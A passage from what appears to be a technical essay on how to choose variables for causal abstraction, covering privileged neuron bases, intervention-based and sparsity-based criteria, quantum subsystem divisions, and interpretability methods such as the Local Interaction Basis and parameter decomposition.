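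The six groups are disjoint and look much like the clusters of a high-level model with a variable for the state. But they cover fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the circuit, and the researchers chose them by hand. Scaling a group up or down is also weaker evidence than an interchange intervention, which would replace the Texas group's activations with those from a question about another state and check whether the model answers with that state's capital. A small circuit shows that few neurons are enough for a task, but not that each of them belongs to only one variable.

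### When a privileged coordinate carries a concept

People who call a basis privileged may mean that the architecture distinguishes its coordinates, that training has given them unusual statistics, or that each one represents a concept. A useful set of disjoint clusters depends on where the network represents concepts, and neither the architecture nor the statistics is enough to determine that.

Two ReLU neurons are enough to show this for the architecture. Let a and b be two input bits, and let

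n₁ = ReLU(a + b), n₂ = ReLU(1 + a − b).

| a | b | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The later weights can recover a as (n₁ + n₂ − 1)/2 and b as (n₁ − n₂ + 1)/2. But n₁ is 1 whenever the bits differ, and n₂ is 1 whenever they agree, so neither neuron determines either bit on its own, and the clusters for a and b must each include both neurons. The neurons are still privileged, because the ReLU would distort a rotated version of the layer on inputs that make one of the sums negative. None of the four inputs makes a sum negative, so the architecture gives no reason here for the bits to line up with the neurons.

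A layer can also store more features than it has neurons by using directions that are not all perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons could store three features along directions 120 degrees apart, as long as few of them are active at once. Disjoint clusters of neurons could then hold at most two of the three features, and rotating the layer would not help because it would still have only two coordinates.

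Trained networks show both patterns. McCann analysed a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match, and found that the model spreads its computation over all 256 ReLU neurons in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most important neurons for subject–verb agreement activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds to plural nouns across languages, which is much closer to a single concept.

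The architecture seems to make alignment more likely. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in a layer of an image classifier matched a human concept, then rotated the layer and counted again. The number fell in a standard network, which applies a ReLU there. When they removed this ReLU and retrained the network, rotation no longer reduced the number, but far fewer units matched a concept even before rotation.

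Unusual statistics are weaker evidence for choosing a coordinate as a low-level variable, because outliers mostly reflect the optimiser. A stream coordinate that equals 20 on every input would raise the kurtosis to about 74 but carry no information. An interchange intervention on it would change nothing, so it would belong in the leftover cell of a constructive abstraction. Conversely, the models trained with built-in rotations performed as well as the original with a kurtosis of 3 in the stream, so a network doesn't need outlier coordinates to store the information it uses.

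Some directions in the stream have a role that doesn't depend on the axes. The unembedding reads one direction for each token, and if we rotate the stream, these directions rotate with it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses the predicted token's direction as a reference for describing the rest of the stream. In a post about this work, Guda reports removing that direction and scrambling activations along the few remaining directions where they vary most. The model's text then changed at token 1.2 on average, compared with token 23 for a random set of directions. The comparison is not quite even, because scrambling directions with more variation also changes the stream more.

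Such directions cannot provide disjoint clusters for every token. Oskin's models have 50,257 tokens but only 768 stream coordinates, so most token directions are linear combinations of others, and no translation of the stream can give each one its own coordinate.

Developers can also train a network so that its coordinates are more likely to carry concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them. Rotating the stream would generally make many of the zero weights nonzero, so the stream lacks the rotational symmetry it has in an ordinary transformer. In the resulting circuits, both neurons and stream coordinates often correspond to natural concepts,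 though making the weights sparser also makes the models less capable. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication on three language tasks and argues that the method used to extract the circuits can misrepresent how the full model works.

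## Fixing the variables by the interventions that are possible

A network's architecture can single out some of its coordinates, but patients and economies have no architecture that someone wrote down. A more general proposal is to let the possible interventions on a system determine its variables. It has three premises:

1. Some interventions are primitive. Each acts on one thing at a time, and all other interventions are combinations of them.
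2. A system's variables are the quantities that primitive interventions set separately.
3. Given those variables, it is a matter of fact which of them a high-level variable depends on, and therefore whether two clusters overlap.

Suppose one drug changes a patient's LDL but not HDL, and another changes HDL but not LDL. The low-level variables are then LDL and HDL, and a high-level model with one variable for their sum and another for their difference has overlapping clusters. If one drug instead changed only the sum and the other only the difference, the sum and difference would be the low-level variables, and the same high-level model would have disjoint clusters. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* considers the possibility that one drug might change LDL and another might change total cholesterol but not the difference between LDL and HDL.

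Geiger, Harding and Icard describe translation in similar terms. On their account, the variables we divide a system into depend on which operations we accept as primitive. Operations that combine like hard interventions always define a set of variables. This result supports the second premise, but the first is harder to defend.

### Setting total cholesterol to medium

The cholesterol trials show what goes wrong when an intervention acts on more than one thing. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines consider a hypothetical population in which HDL and LDL are independent and each is either low or high. HDL prevents heart disease and LDL causes it.

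| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

About 48% of the whole population has heart disease, and 61% of the people with medium total cholesterol do. Neither figure predicts the rate of heart disease if an experimenter sets everyone's total to medium. That rate is 10% if the experimenter makes HDL high and LDL low, and 80% if the experimenter makes HDL low and LDL high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would produce only one number, without revealing that a different drug would have produced another. Spirtes and Scheines regard the full range of effects, or simply "can't tell", as a better answer.

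In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 30% when the total is medium. Both ways of setting the total then have the same effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. Setting the total therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but an ambiguous effect on the other disease.

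We can't decide whether total cholesterol is one thing without saying which effects we care about. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* builds this into its definition of a well-defined intervention. An intervention is well-defined exactly when the effect we want to learn about is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to find it.

In a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease, the clusters are disjoint in both versions. They overlap only if we add HDL, the cause of the other disease, as a high-level variable.

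### How redefined variables change the causal graph

If the choice of variables made no difference to causal conclusions, we could leave it to convenience. Spirtes shows that it does make a difference. Suppose two particles sit at positions p₁ and p₂ on a line and do not affect each other. We can describe them equally well by

c = 2p₁ + p₂ and d = p₁ + 2p₂.

If p₁ is 2 and p₂ is 3, then c is 7 and d is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes c to 3 and d to 6, so changing one position changes both new variables. Conversely, to set c to 1 while keeping d at 8, an experimenter has to move the first particle to −2 and the second to 5.

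The statistics change too. If the two positions are independent and have equal variance, c and d have a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other, and no earlier event is a common cause of both, because c and d describe the same facts as the positions rather than being effects of them. Researchers who infer causal graphs from correlations usually assume this cannot happen.

Arrows can also appear where there were none. In another of Spirtes's examples, A causes B and nothing causes A except its own noise term. At each time step A takes the value e_A, and B takes the value 3A + e_B, where A is the value from the step before. Let C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, and combine the noise terms in the same way into e_C and e_D. The new mechanisms are

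C = e_C + 2C − D and D = e_D + 4C − 2D,

with the values on the right again coming from the step before. If e_A is 1 and e_B is 0, the system settles at A = 1 and B = 3, which is C = 5 and D = 7. The new equations agree, since 2 + 10 − 7 = 5 and 1 + 20 − 14 = 7. But a graph with a single arrow from A to B has become one in which C and D cause each other.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear models in general. The title refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. If x = Bx + e, then y = Tx satisfies y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te for every invertible matrix T. The new equations are still linear, though they may contain loops and correlated noise. Eberhardt therefore asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler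 causal systems, can help us choose between such sets of variables.

An obvious reply is that the particles' positions are the right variables because each position belongs to its own region of space, whereas c and d each involve both regions. To change c and keep d constant, someone would have to coordinate two distant changes at the same instant, and no signal travels fast enough for that. Spirtes accepts that this may make the positions the right variables here, but gives two reasons why it does not settle the choice of variables in general.

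We can predict the effects of a manipulation even if no one can perform it reliably or on purpose. When we pass a law or give a drug, we often don't know in advance which variable it changes by itself. Many variables also don't occupy separate places. A person's IQ and authoritarianism are properties of the same person, and GDP and inflation are properties of the same economy.

In *The problem of variable choice*, Woodward (2016) assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing within a broadly interventionist account of causation. This is more modest than the three premises, because we can rank sets of variables without supposing that one set is correct. But if two sets rank equally and disagree about whether the clusters overlap, there is no fact about whether the clusters are disjoint.

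### Starting from elementary actions

An intervention on X is usually defined as an action that affects other variables only through X. To check whether an action meets this definition, we need to know what X causes, which is what we intervene to find out. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) avoids this circularity by starting from a set of elementary actions and deriving the causal graph from them.

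For two variables, X causes Y if every elementary action changes either the distribution of X or the distribution of Y given X, but not both. For example, a child puts a ball on a sloping track at position X, and two light barriers further down measure its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on them. Moving the barriers changes only how the measured speed depends on the starting position. The position therefore causes the speed. The reverse does not hold, because to change the speeds without changing which starting positions go with each speed, we would have to replace the child and move the barriers in just the right combination.

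The definition also applies where nobody can identify a mechanism. For example, an urn of blue and red balls might allow two kinds of elementary action: swapping a ball for one of the other colour, and adding or removing a red ball. A swap changes both counts but preserves their sum, so the number of red balls is still the same total minus the number of blue ones. Adding or removing a red ball changes this relation without changing the blue count. By the definition, the blue count therefore causes the red count. If the second kind of action added or removed blue balls instead, the red count would cause the blue count, even though swaps are symmetric between the colours. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that whether an action is an intervention on a given variable depends on which other actions are elementary.

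Elementary actions determine the arrows once we have chosen the variables, but the urn also shows that they do not always determine which variables to choose. Its actions fit another pair of variables, the blue count and the total, just as well. Swaps change only the blue count, and adding or removing red balls changes only the total, so the graph for this pair has no arrow. A high-level model with one variable for the blue count and one for the total has disjoint clusters if these are also the low-level variables, but overlapping clusters if the low-level variables are the blue and red counts.

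We could require that a primitive action change only one variable, which would favour the blue count and the total. But flipping a switch also changes the lamp, and we would not want to disqualify the switch. If we allow changes that are effects of the first change, we again need to know the causal graph.

Disjoint clusters can fail to determine even the direction of causation. In another example, X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, each by copying. The high-level variables are the average of X₁ and X₂ and the average of Y₁ and Y₂, so their clusters do not overlap. Someone who can intervene only on X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that the X average causes the Y average, while someone who can intervene only on X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the opposite.

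Janzing and Garrido Mejia give no general criterion for what makes an action elementary, but they suggest that one could come from physics. In quantum computing, for instance, researchers count an operation as elementary because they can describe a physical interaction that carries it out.

### Recovering variables from interventions on one at a time

This view has a mathematical counterpart in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causal variables from data such as images. Suppose hidden variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) produce an observation x = g(z), where g is invertible. Li and colleagues note that observations alone are not enough to recover z.

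Knowing that the hidden variables are independent does not help identify them. If they are continuous, we can stretch each one until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate them together, and undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on several old ones. If we change g to match, the observations are exactly the same.

Interventions can remove this freedom. Brehmer and colleagues proved a theorem in 2022, which Li and colleagues take as their starting point, about pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention. Nobody records which variable the intervention hit. The theorem has these conditions:

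- The causal graph has no loops, and the hidden variables' noise terms are independent of one another.
- The same smooth, invertible function g produces both observations in a pair.
- Each intervention cuts its target off from its causes and gives it a new random value, while the noise terms of all other variables stay the same.
- The researcher knows how many hidden variables there are.
- Every hidden variable has some chance of being the only target.

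Any two models of this kind that give the same distribution of pairs then have the same graph and the same variables, up to reordering and a separate invertible recoding of each variable, such as rescaling.

Two variables, z₁ and z₂, that do not affect each other are enough to show the main idea. Suppose a learned model has variables w₁ and w₂, also without an arrow between them. An intervention on z₁ leaves z₂ unchanged, so the observations before and after it must also differ in only one of the learned variables, say w₁. Smoothness ensures that it is the same learned variable everywhere, so w₂ is a function of z₂ alone. When an intervention changes z₂, w₂ must change, because otherwise it would carry no information. Only one learned variable can change, so w₁ stays the same and is therefore a function of z₁ alone. Any mixture of z₁ and z₂, such as a rotation, would have changed both learned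 variables.

If there are arrows, it also matters that interventions cut a variable off from its causes. Suppose z₁ causes z₂ through z₂ = z₁ + e₂, and a rival model uses the variables w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = z₂ − z₁, with no arrow between them. An intervention on z₁ changes only w₁, as the rival model requires. But an intervention on z₂ makes it independent of z₁, so the new w₂ depends on z₁. In the rival model, an intervention on w₂ should make it independent of w₁, so the data are inconsistent with this model. We couldn't run this test on the urn because its actions only move a count up or down by one. An action that set the red count to 10 whatever the blue count was would have let us choose between the red count and the total.

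The theorem allows only changes of variables that preserve every constructive abstraction built on the single variables. Given interventions of the right kind, whether clusters are disjoint is therefore a matter of fact, as the third premise requires. But the theorem assumes that each intervention acts on a single z. If the world's interventions acted on c and d one at a time instead of on the particles' positions, the same theorem would recover c and d. The choice of variables therefore depends on which interventions we treat as primitive, and the theorem doesn't justify that choice. It also needs a lot of data of a particular kind, since in many systems nobody can intervene on every variable separately. If interventions act on groups of variables, we may recover only blocks of variables.

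### Who decides what counts as an intervention

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to show how easily the first premise becomes circular. Sofia believes that A causes B. She asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep varying as before. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well. Omar tries again, A varies as she predicted, and she takes this as proof that she was right.

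Sofia accepts an action as the intended intervention only if its outcome matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, every causal model that fits the observational data, including one in which B causes A, passes every possible experiment.

It is hard to avoid the circle without giving something up. Jørgensen and colleagues list four reasonable requirements on a rule for interpreting actions as interventions:

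- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions we consider.
- An action that creates dependencies which the causal graph forbids does not count as any intervention.

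They prove that any rule that meets all four requirements is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change something. Suppose an action counts as setting B to 5. By the last requirement, its results are consistent with the graph, so some intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one on several variables, predicts them exactly. We can add this intervention to our list without affecting how we interpret the action. The action must then count as the added intervention too, so the two interventions must have the same predicted results. The action therefore counted as setting B to 5 only because its results matched the prediction.

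One solution is to drop the second requirement and count any action that makes B equal to 5 as setting B, whatever else it does. Experiments can then refute a model. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a version of the cholesterol example in which LDL and HDL vary independently around 0 with variance 1, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Without interventions, the average score is ½ higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the average total by 1 will raise the average score by ½. But a diet that raises LDL by 1 raises the average total by 1 and the average score by 2, which refutes the model even for someone who has never heard of LDL. Under Sofia's rule, a defender could reply that the diet must also have acted on the heart directly.

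Under this rule, a single action that affects several variables at once can refute a good model. Omar's first attempt would count against the claim that A causes B, even if A does cause B. The rule works only if the available actions already affect one variable at a time, which the first premise assumes.

This rule makes the choice of variables depend on the available actions. Suppose a system has four equally likely states, and every available action forces it into one particular state. We could describe it with one four-valued variable or with two independent bits. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the two-bit description fails. An action that sets the second bit to 0 also fixes the first, but the two-bit description predicts that the first will remain random. The two-bit description would pass if the actions set each bit separately.

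Another option is to count only the simplest action that achieves a given result. If volunteers in a study of smoking also take up rigorous exercise, we would not say the study measures the effect of smoking, because there was a simpler way to make them smoke. But this rule needs a measure of simplicity. In one example, a person can go to any of three places on the left or three on the right. On the left, the middle place gives a penalty and the other two give a reward. The model predicts that going left gives a reward two times in three. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a place there at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always ends up at the middle place, and the model is wrong.

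Jørgensen and colleagues add that the measure must not come from the causal model itself. Counting how many variables an action changes would be circular, because the count depends on which variables we chose. In established sciences, experimental protocols and background knowledge often settle what counts as an intervention without anyone stating it. Jørgensen and colleagues see no such agreement about language models. Someone who wants to make a model more honest could use any of several training methods, and it is unclear whether these are all the same intervention on honesty.

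### Networks, where every edit is easy

Activations inside a network look like a better case. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction normally faces a regress, because it explains interventions on high-level variables through interventions on low-level ones, which seem to need a still lower level to explain them. They regard artificial neural networks as an exception, because engineers built the network to be a causal model with a known graph. This gives us a reason, independent of any experiment, to accept one model as the right one, and it seems clear what overwriting a neuron means.

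This reply works well for neurons after a ReLU, where the architecture rules out most other coordinates. It is weaker for the residual stream, because engineers could have built a transformer with the same architecture and outputs whose weights absorb a rotation of the stream. That transformer is also a causal model, and overwriting one of its coordinates is just as clear an operation. The engineers' choice determines which numbers the computer stores, but anyone can convert one transformer into the other.

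Ease of intervention gives us no reason to prefer neurons to rotations, though it might exclude a lookup table with an entry for every pair of possible texts. As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, only the computation our tools require limits what we can observe and change in a network. To set one coordinate of a rotated stream, we compute a weighted sum of the activations and add a multiple of one vector. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, this takes about 2,560 multiplications. A model with 200 million parameters already performs roughly 200 million for each token, so the edit adds about a thousandth of one percent. Non-linear maps take more computation, but the reversible networks that aligned almost any algorithm with a network still run quickly.

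We could call an edit primitive if it changes only one stored number. That would select the standard coordinates, but the argument is circular in the way Jørgensen and colleagues warn about, because how many numbers an edit changes depends on the coordinates we use.

A stricter view would accept only the interventions available to people who use the network, such as changing a word in the prompt. Janzing and Garrido Mejia discuss this option for a box with knobs on the outside and an unknown mechanism inside. We could treat the knobs as the only variables anyone can intervene on, and study only their effects. They consider this solution too easy, because it gives up on understanding the causal processes inside the box. In a network, these interventions would single out only the input variables, leaving the choice of variables in the hidden layers open.

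## Fixing the variables by how sparsely they interact

If the available interventions don't determine which variables to use, the way the system works might. One proposal is to prefer variables that each depend on only a few others. In Wentworth's fluid, densities looked like better variables than particles for this reason. If only one set of variables were sparse in this sense, whether two clusters overlap would again be a fact about the system.

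### A separate translation for every layer

The proposal fails if each layer of a network can have its own translation. Suppose every step f_l, from layer l − 1 to layer l, is invertible. Leave the inputs alone, so that T₀ is the identity, and choose the other translations in order:

T_l = T_{l−1} ∘ f_l⁻¹.

The translated step is T_l ∘ f_l ∘ T_{l−1}⁻¹. Since T_l = T_{l−1} ∘ f_l⁻¹, this step is the identity, so each new variable is a copy of one variable from the layer before.

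For example, suppose a step maps the bits (x₁, x₂) to h₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and h₂ = x₂, so h₁ has two parents. If we instead describe the second layer by k₁ = h₁ XOR h₂ and k₂ = h₂, then k₁ = x₁ and k₂ = x₂.

The computation has moved to the end of the network, where the last step must now work out the whole answer from a copy of the input. We could try to prevent this by fixing the output too and counting the arrows in every step. But suppose g₁, …, g_L are any other invertible steps that together compute the same function as f₁, …, f_L. The translations

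T_l = g_l ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ f₁⁻¹ ∘ … ∘ f_l⁻¹

turn each f_l into g_l, and T_L is the identity, so the output keeps its meaning. The sparsest description of the network is therefore the sparsest way to compute its function in L invertible steps, whether or not the network computes it that way. Two such networks with the same function, depth and layer sizes get the same description, much as they got the same list of algorithms from the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

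### One set of variables for every step

Sparsity is more informative about a system that applies the same rule F at every step, if we must use the same variables before and after each step. A translation T then turns F into T ∘ F ∘ T⁻¹, so T can no longer cancel F. If F changes any state, the translated rule does too.

Suppose two bits, x₁ and x₂, swap values at each step. Each bit's next value depends on one variable, so there are two arrows. If we replace x₁ with a = x₁ XOR x₂, then a never changes, but the next value of x₂ is a XOR x₂, which depends on both variables. This pair therefore has three arrows, as does the pair a and x₁. In the AND network, constructive abstraction gave no reason to prefer one of these sets, but here sparsity favors x₁ and x₂ because they have the fewest arrows.

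A system of ten bits, in which each bit's next value depends on at most three of the ten, shows how restrictive sparsity is. There are 120 ways to choose three bits out of ten and 2⁸ = 256 functions from three bits to one, so each bit has at most 120 × 256 = 30,720 possible mechanisms. The ten bits together have at most 30,720¹⁰, or about 2¹⁴⁹, combinations of mechanisms. This is an upper bound because it counts some functions more than once, namely those that ignore one of their three inputs.

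Ten bits have 1,024 states, and a rule assigns each state a successor, so there are 1,024^1,024 = 2^10,240 rules. Many of them are the same dynamics in different variables. If we draw an arrow from each state to its successor, two rules differ only by a relabelling when their drawings have the same shape. There are 1,024! ways to relabel the states, or about 2^8,769, so the number of shapes is at least 2^10,240 / 2^8,769 = 2^1,471. The true number is higher because relabelling a symmetrical drawing often gives the same rule again. OEIS's *A001372*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives an approximate formula for n states:

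number of shapes ≈ 0.4429 × 2.9558ⁿ / √n.

For 1,024 states, there are about 2^1,595 shapes. Each sparse rule has one shape, so at most 2^149 of these shapes are sparse in at least one set of ten bits. Similarly, at most one rule in 2^1,322 can be made sparse by relabelling. Most dynamics are not sparse in any variables, so a system that is sparse in some variables has an unusual property that no choice of description could have created.

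The bound still works under much looser conditions. If each bit may depend on seven of the ten, there are at most 2^1,349 rules. If a sparse rule may instead give the wrong successor for any 50 states, there are about 2^933.

The counting argument does not work for reversible rules on ten bits. In a reversible rule every state lies on a cycle, so the shape is a list of cycle lengths that add up to 1,024. There are about 2¹⁰⁶ such lists, fewer than our upper bound of 2¹⁴⁹ on the number of sparse rules. With twelve bits there are about 2²²² lists and at most 2¹⁸⁹ sparse rules, so most lists again belong to no sparse rule.

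### When several sets of variables are equally sparse

A system can also be equally sparse in more than one set of variables. Suppose the next value of x₁ is x₂, and the next value of x₂ is a = x₁ XOR x₂. The next value of a is then x₂ XOR a, which equals x₁. Each quantity takes the value of the next one in the cycle x₁, x₂, a, so any two of them describe the system with three arrows. The rule gives no reason to prefer one pair, but a high-level model with variables for x₁ and x₂ has disjoint clusters only if the low-level variables are also x₁ and x₂.

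A similar ambiguity arises in every reversible system whose variables interact, so sparsity alone can never single out one set of variables for such a system. The system's rule F can itself serve as the translation, which makes each new variable the value an old variable will have one step later. The translated rule is F ∘ F ∘ F⁻¹, which equals F, so the new variables interact exactly as sparsely as the old ones. The two sets are the same, apart from order and recoding, only if F just moves values between variables and recodes them one at a time, in which case no variable ever combines information from two others.

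Fixed inputs can break such a tie. If the first input bit goes into x₁ and the second into x₂, then the variable "the value x₂ will have one step later" depends on both bits, and we can penalize it for the extra arrow.

### Subsystems from a list of energies

Physicists face a quantum version of this problem. Dividing the system into subsystems, such as ten qubits, corresponds to factorising the state space. The Hamiltonian corresponds to the rule. It is a matrix that determines how the state changes, and its eigenvalues are the system's possible energies. A change of variables is a unitary matrix, the complex version of a rotation. It can make the Hamiltonian look completely different, but it can't change the list of energies, just as relabelling can't change the cycle lengths of a reversible rule.

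*Unveiling Order from Chaos by approximate 2-localization of random matrices* (Loizeau, Morone and Sels, 2023) gives a simple example. Let the energy of three qubits be the product of three quantities, one per qubit, each of which is 1 or −1. In these variables, all three qubits interact. Four of the eight energies are 1 and four are −1, just as they could be if the energy depended on only one qubit, so some change of variables removes the interaction.

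Cotler, Penington and Ranard ask in *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017) when the energies alone determine the subsystems, given that interactions must be local. One version of locality requires the Hamiltonian to be a sum of terms that each involve at most two subsystems. A stricter version lets each subsystem interact with only a few neighbours, which is closer to the requirement on the ten bits.

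Most Hamiltonians have no local division even in the weaker sense. For ten qubits, a Hamiltonian with only pairwise terms is specified by 436 numbers: 1 constant, 3 coefficients for each qubit and 9 for each of the 45 pairs. A list of energies has 1,024 entries. The lists that pairwise Hamiltonians can produce therefore form a set of at most 436 dimensions in a 1,024-dimensional space, and a Hamiltonian chosen at random has probability zero of producing one of them.

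Uniqueness is harder to prove. With 1,024 energies to match and only 436 coefficients to adjust, we would expect at most one solution, but counting alone does not guarantee this. Cotler and colleagues treat two local Hamiltonians as equivalent if they differ only by changes of variables inside single subsystems, a reordering of the subsystems, or a transposition of the matrix. They call two inequivalent local Hamiltonians with the same energies duals, and prove two theorems about them:

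- If one Hamiltonian in a class has no duals arbitrarily close to it, then almost all Hamiltonians in that class have only finitely many duals.
- In that case almost all of them have the same number of duals, provided we also count duals with complex coefficients.

The first proof restates the condition that there are no nearby duals as the condition that a polynomial in the coefficients is non-zero. A polynomial that is non-zero at one point is non-zero almost everywhere, so one example with no nearby duals proves that almost every member of the class has none.

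Cotler and colleagues looked for the examples numerically, first computing which small local changes to a random pairwise Hamiltonian on ten qubits would leave every energy the same. These changes formed a 30-dimensional space, exactly the dimension produced by rotating each qubit separately. Almost all such Hamiltonians therefore have finitely many duals. To find a class with none, they turned to chains of six qubits with the same interaction between every pair of neighbours. In 1,000 trials, a search for another Hamiltonian with the same energies found only the original or an equivalent one. This is good evidence for small chains but not proof, since a search can miss solutions. The extension to systems of any size is a conjecture.

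The Ising model, a chain of spins in which neighbours interact, is an exception. We can describe it by the spins or, using the same XOR recoding as before, by whether each pair of neighbouring spins agrees. The Hamiltonian is local in both descriptions.

### How much the energies leave open

The existence result depends on requiring exact locality. Cotler and colleagues thought their count suggested that most Hamiltonians are not even approximately local. Loizeau and colleagues then fitted pairwise Hamiltonians to the energies of random matrices. The fit was exact for up to six qubits, and for larger systems, up to 14 qubits, the error fell exponentially with the number of qubits. Nearly any quantum system of this kind may therefore have an almost exactly local description, in which case finding one is not much evidence about the system.

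In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) divide a system from its environment so that the two become entangled as slowly as possible and the system's position spreads as little as possible. They find that a generic Hamiltonian has no division with this nearly classical behaviour. In *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, Loizeau and Sels (2024) only minimise the interaction between two halves. If there is no interaction, every total energy is the sum of one energy from each half. The energies 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be formed this way, with 0 or 1 from one half and 0 or 2 from the other, but 0, 1, 2 and 4 cannot. For random matrices, the leftover interaction again shrinks exponentially with size. Loizeau and Sels leave open whether the best division is unique, apart from changes inside each half.

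Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, argues that the Hamiltonian doesn't determine the division into subsystems, for a reason similar to the one about reversible rules. For ten qubits, the changes of variables that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged form a family of at least 1,024 dimensions, while the changes of variables that preserve the division into qubits form a family of only 31. The first family therefore turns one local division into infinitely many others. It includes the system's own evolution in time, so the qubits as they will be in a second are as good a choice as the qubits now. These are different divisions if the evolution entangles the qubits.

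This doesn't refute the theorems of Cotler and colleagues, as Stoica accepts in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021). Cotler and colleagues count two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian looks the same in both. The energies usually determine only the pattern of interactions, and many different sets of physical quantities can have the same pattern. This is a serious gap for disjoint clusters, because whether they overlap depends on the quantities themselves. In *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026), Stoica continues the dispute by rejecting a construction by Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio that was meant to give a unique division.

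### The Local Interaction Basis

A neural network's fixed inputs and outputs remove some of this freedom, and researchers can remove more by restricting the translations. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) gives each layer its own translation but allows only linear ones. The identity construction would still work in a network of purely linear layers. But a non-linear step responds differently to different inputs, so one linear map per layer can't undo it for every input.

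Their method has two stages:

1. In each layer, find the directions along which the activations vary independently, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to have variance 1.
2. Working back from the output, measure how strongly each new variable in the next layer responds to each direction in this one, over the whole dataset. Rotate the axes to line up with the main directions of influence (the singular vectors of the matrix of responses), drop directions that have no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

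This gives the sparsest possible interactions for a single input. It is a reasonable guess for a whole dataset, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no proof that it is optimal there.

The result doesn't depend on which linear coordinates we start from. If we apply an invertible linear map to a hidden layer first, the rescaling in the first stage undoes all of it except a rotation, and the second stage determines the rotation, apart from signs and ties. The method was designed to have this property. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many different parameter settings implement the same function, and that a description unaffected by such differences should be easier to interpret. A non-linear recoding, such as cubing every activation, would change the result.

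The method did best on small networks. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared it with principal components, which is roughly the first stage alone, by removing as many interactions as possible under each without hurting performance. On image classifiers, the new coordinates needed fewer interactions in every layer of all five networks. The new coordinates also concentrated the difference between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer. Setting this direction to the typical value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. On five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new coordinates were sparser across the attention layer in every model, but across the feed-forward layer in only three.

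In GPT2-small, a language model, 80% to 95% of the interactions could be removed in either set of coordinates before the loss rose by 0.1. The new coordinates were slightly sparser on average but no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in this form does not apply to large language models. One possible reason is that the method assumes a layer has no more features than coordinates, which is false under superposition.

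### Splitting the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, several of the same researchers then turned from activations to weights (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). They write all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors, called components. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, optimises the components to add up to the original weights. It also tries to use as few of them as possible for any one input and to keep each one simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and span few layers. In three toy models with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms with a small error, including mechanisms spread over several layers and those of a network that computed more functions than it had neurons.

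The method was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of rank one. Such a piece reads the activations along one direction and writes along another. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter for each input, and training removes the others in random amounts to check that the output stays the same. (*Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes, reconstructs gradients instead of the weights themselves.)

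Random removals can miss a combination that damages the output, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also search for the removals that damage it most. For example, if two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. The method also penalises pieces that matter for too many inputs, since such a piece may combine unrelated mechanisms.

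| Method | What it optimises | Linear changes to hidden activations that leave the objective or result unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | Alignment with the directions that influence the next layer | Any invertible map |
| Attribution-based | Exact sum, few components per input, low rank | Rotations the weights can absorb |
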